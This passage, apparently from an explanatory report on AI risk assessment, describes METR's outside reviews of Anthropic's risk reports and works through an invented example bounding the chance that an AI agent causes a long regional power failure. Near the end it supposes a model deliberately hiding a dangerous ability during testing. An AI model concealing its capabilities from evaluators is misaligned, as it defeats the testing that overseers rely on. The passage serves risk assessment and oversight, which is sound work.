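Acting on expected capability avoids waiting for a test of a finished model to confirm the danger, but outsiders can't easily check an expectation the way they can repeat a test.

### Who checks the companies

METR's reviews are the most detailed outside checks, though their terms have varied. Anthropic could veto publication of the February review, but it removed nothing. It had the same right over a short review of the August misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review relied solely on the company's internal report, so the reviewers could assess the report's reasoning but not verify its facts.

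The November assessment went much further. For eleven weeks METR had access to internal data and interviewed staff, and it kept control of its conclusions. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up. Readers know that a qualified outsider has seen the evidence, but they can't check the outsider's work. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller's report on igniting the atmosphere stayed secret for similar reasons and had no outside evaluator.

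METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The pilot assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

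### Bounding one hazard: a long power failure

Suppose an assessor has to estimate the likelihood that, within the next year, an AI agent will cause a regional power failure lasting several days. No AI agent has done this before. The inputs below are invented to illustrate the method.

The developer offers a safety argument in three steps. In 300 test runs, its model never broke into a simulated grid control system, so by the rule of three its chance of success is at most 1% per attempt. The developer puts the chance of a serious attempt during the year at 1 in 100. If an attempt succeeds, it gives the grid's operators a 1 in 100 chance of failing to restore power quickly. The product is

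10⁻² × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ a year

The assessor next estimates the chance that this argument is wrong, either because the tests failed to bring out the model's full ability or because a later model has an ability that this one lacks. Suppose the assessor puts that chance at 5% for the model tested. If the entry stays unchanged for a year while the developer releases four new models, each with an independent 5% chance of having the missing ability, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A range of 5% to 20% covers both situations.

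The assessor also needs the probability of a long power failure if the argument is wrong. In that case the probability of the first step rises from 1% to nearly 100%. Changing only that step gives 10⁻⁴, which is probably too low, because an agent that can break into a grid would also attract more people who want to use it and might be better at hindering repairs. If the other two steps rise from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 30 each, the result is about 10⁻³, and at 1 in 10 each it is 10⁻².

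With Ord and colleagues' formula for argument error, the lowest and highest results are

(0.95 × 10⁻⁶) + (0.05 × 10⁻³) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

(0.80 × 10⁻⁶) + (0.20 × 10⁻²) ≈ 2 × 10⁻³

An invented scale can illustrate how this affects the category. On this scale, "extremely remote" means a probability of less than 10⁻⁵ a year, "remote" means 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, "unlikely" means 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, and "possible" means 10⁻³ to 10⁻².

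| Chance that the argument is wrong | Chance of a long power failure if it is | Total per year | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Ignored | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Extremely remote |
| 5% | 10⁻³ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Remote |
| 20% | 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Unlikely |
| 5% | 10⁻² | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Unlikely |
| 20% | 10⁻² | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | Possible |

The hazard moves up one to three categories, and the total is 50 to 2,000 times the developer's figure. As a rough yardstick, Engels and colleagues cite the American standard for nuclear reactors, which requires the frequency of core damage to be below 10⁻⁴ a year. The developer's figure is a hundred times lower than that limit, but three of the four corrected figures do not meet the standard.

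### Which input matters most

The developer's own number hardly affects the total. If better tests lowered it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, the smallest total would fall from 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵.

The most important input is the chance of a power failure if the argument is wrong, because it is the least certain. It varies by a factor of ten here, while the chance that the argument is wrong varies by a factor of four. Further tests of the model would not narrow the range much, since the chance of a power failure depends largely on the grid. Engineers who know whether operators can run substations by hand, how long a restart takes, and which control systems an outsider could reach are better placed to estimate it. A control that works without any computer would lower this chance however capable the next model is.

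It also helps to separate the ways the argument could be wrong. Suppose there is an 8% chance that the testers failed to bring out the model's ability, and a 10⁻³ chance of a long power failure in that case. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the model deliberately hid the ability, and a 10⁻² chance of a long power failure in that case, because a model that conceals a skill is more likely to misuse it. The two cases add 8 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ to the probability of a long power failure. Deliberate concealment is a quarter as likely as poor testing but accounts for about 70% of the combined risk, so the assessor should look hardest for signs of it.

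### What to write beside the category

"Unlikely" would be a reasonable entry for this hazard, since it covers the middle of the range. Alone, though, it would look exactly like an "unlikely" that came from forty years of maintenance records. A few more lines let a later reader see the difference:

| Item | Example entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Category and range | Unlikely; from remote to possible |
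| Argument | The model failed 300 of 300 attempts on a simulated grid; attempts are rare; operators can usually restore power |
| Weakest premise | The tests brought out everything the model can do |
| Who checked it | An outside evaluator, who read the transcripts but did not run the model |
| What ends its validity | A new model or major update; success by any model on a similar test; an incident in which an agent reaches a grid's control system |

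The weakest premise should be specific enough for a reviewer to challenge. If the premise is "the tests brought out everything the model can do", a reviewer can try longer runs, better tools or different instructions. "Uncertainty about future capabilities" is too vague to check in this way.

The line on checking should state what the checker saw. METR's short review in October and its eleven-week assessment in November were both outside reviews of Anthropic, but only the second used the company's internal data.

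The last line should give a date and also list events that would make the entry lapse sooner, even if no replacement is ready. An annual review would have left a July 2026 judgement about breaking into hardened networks in force until July 2027, although new models overturned it within months.
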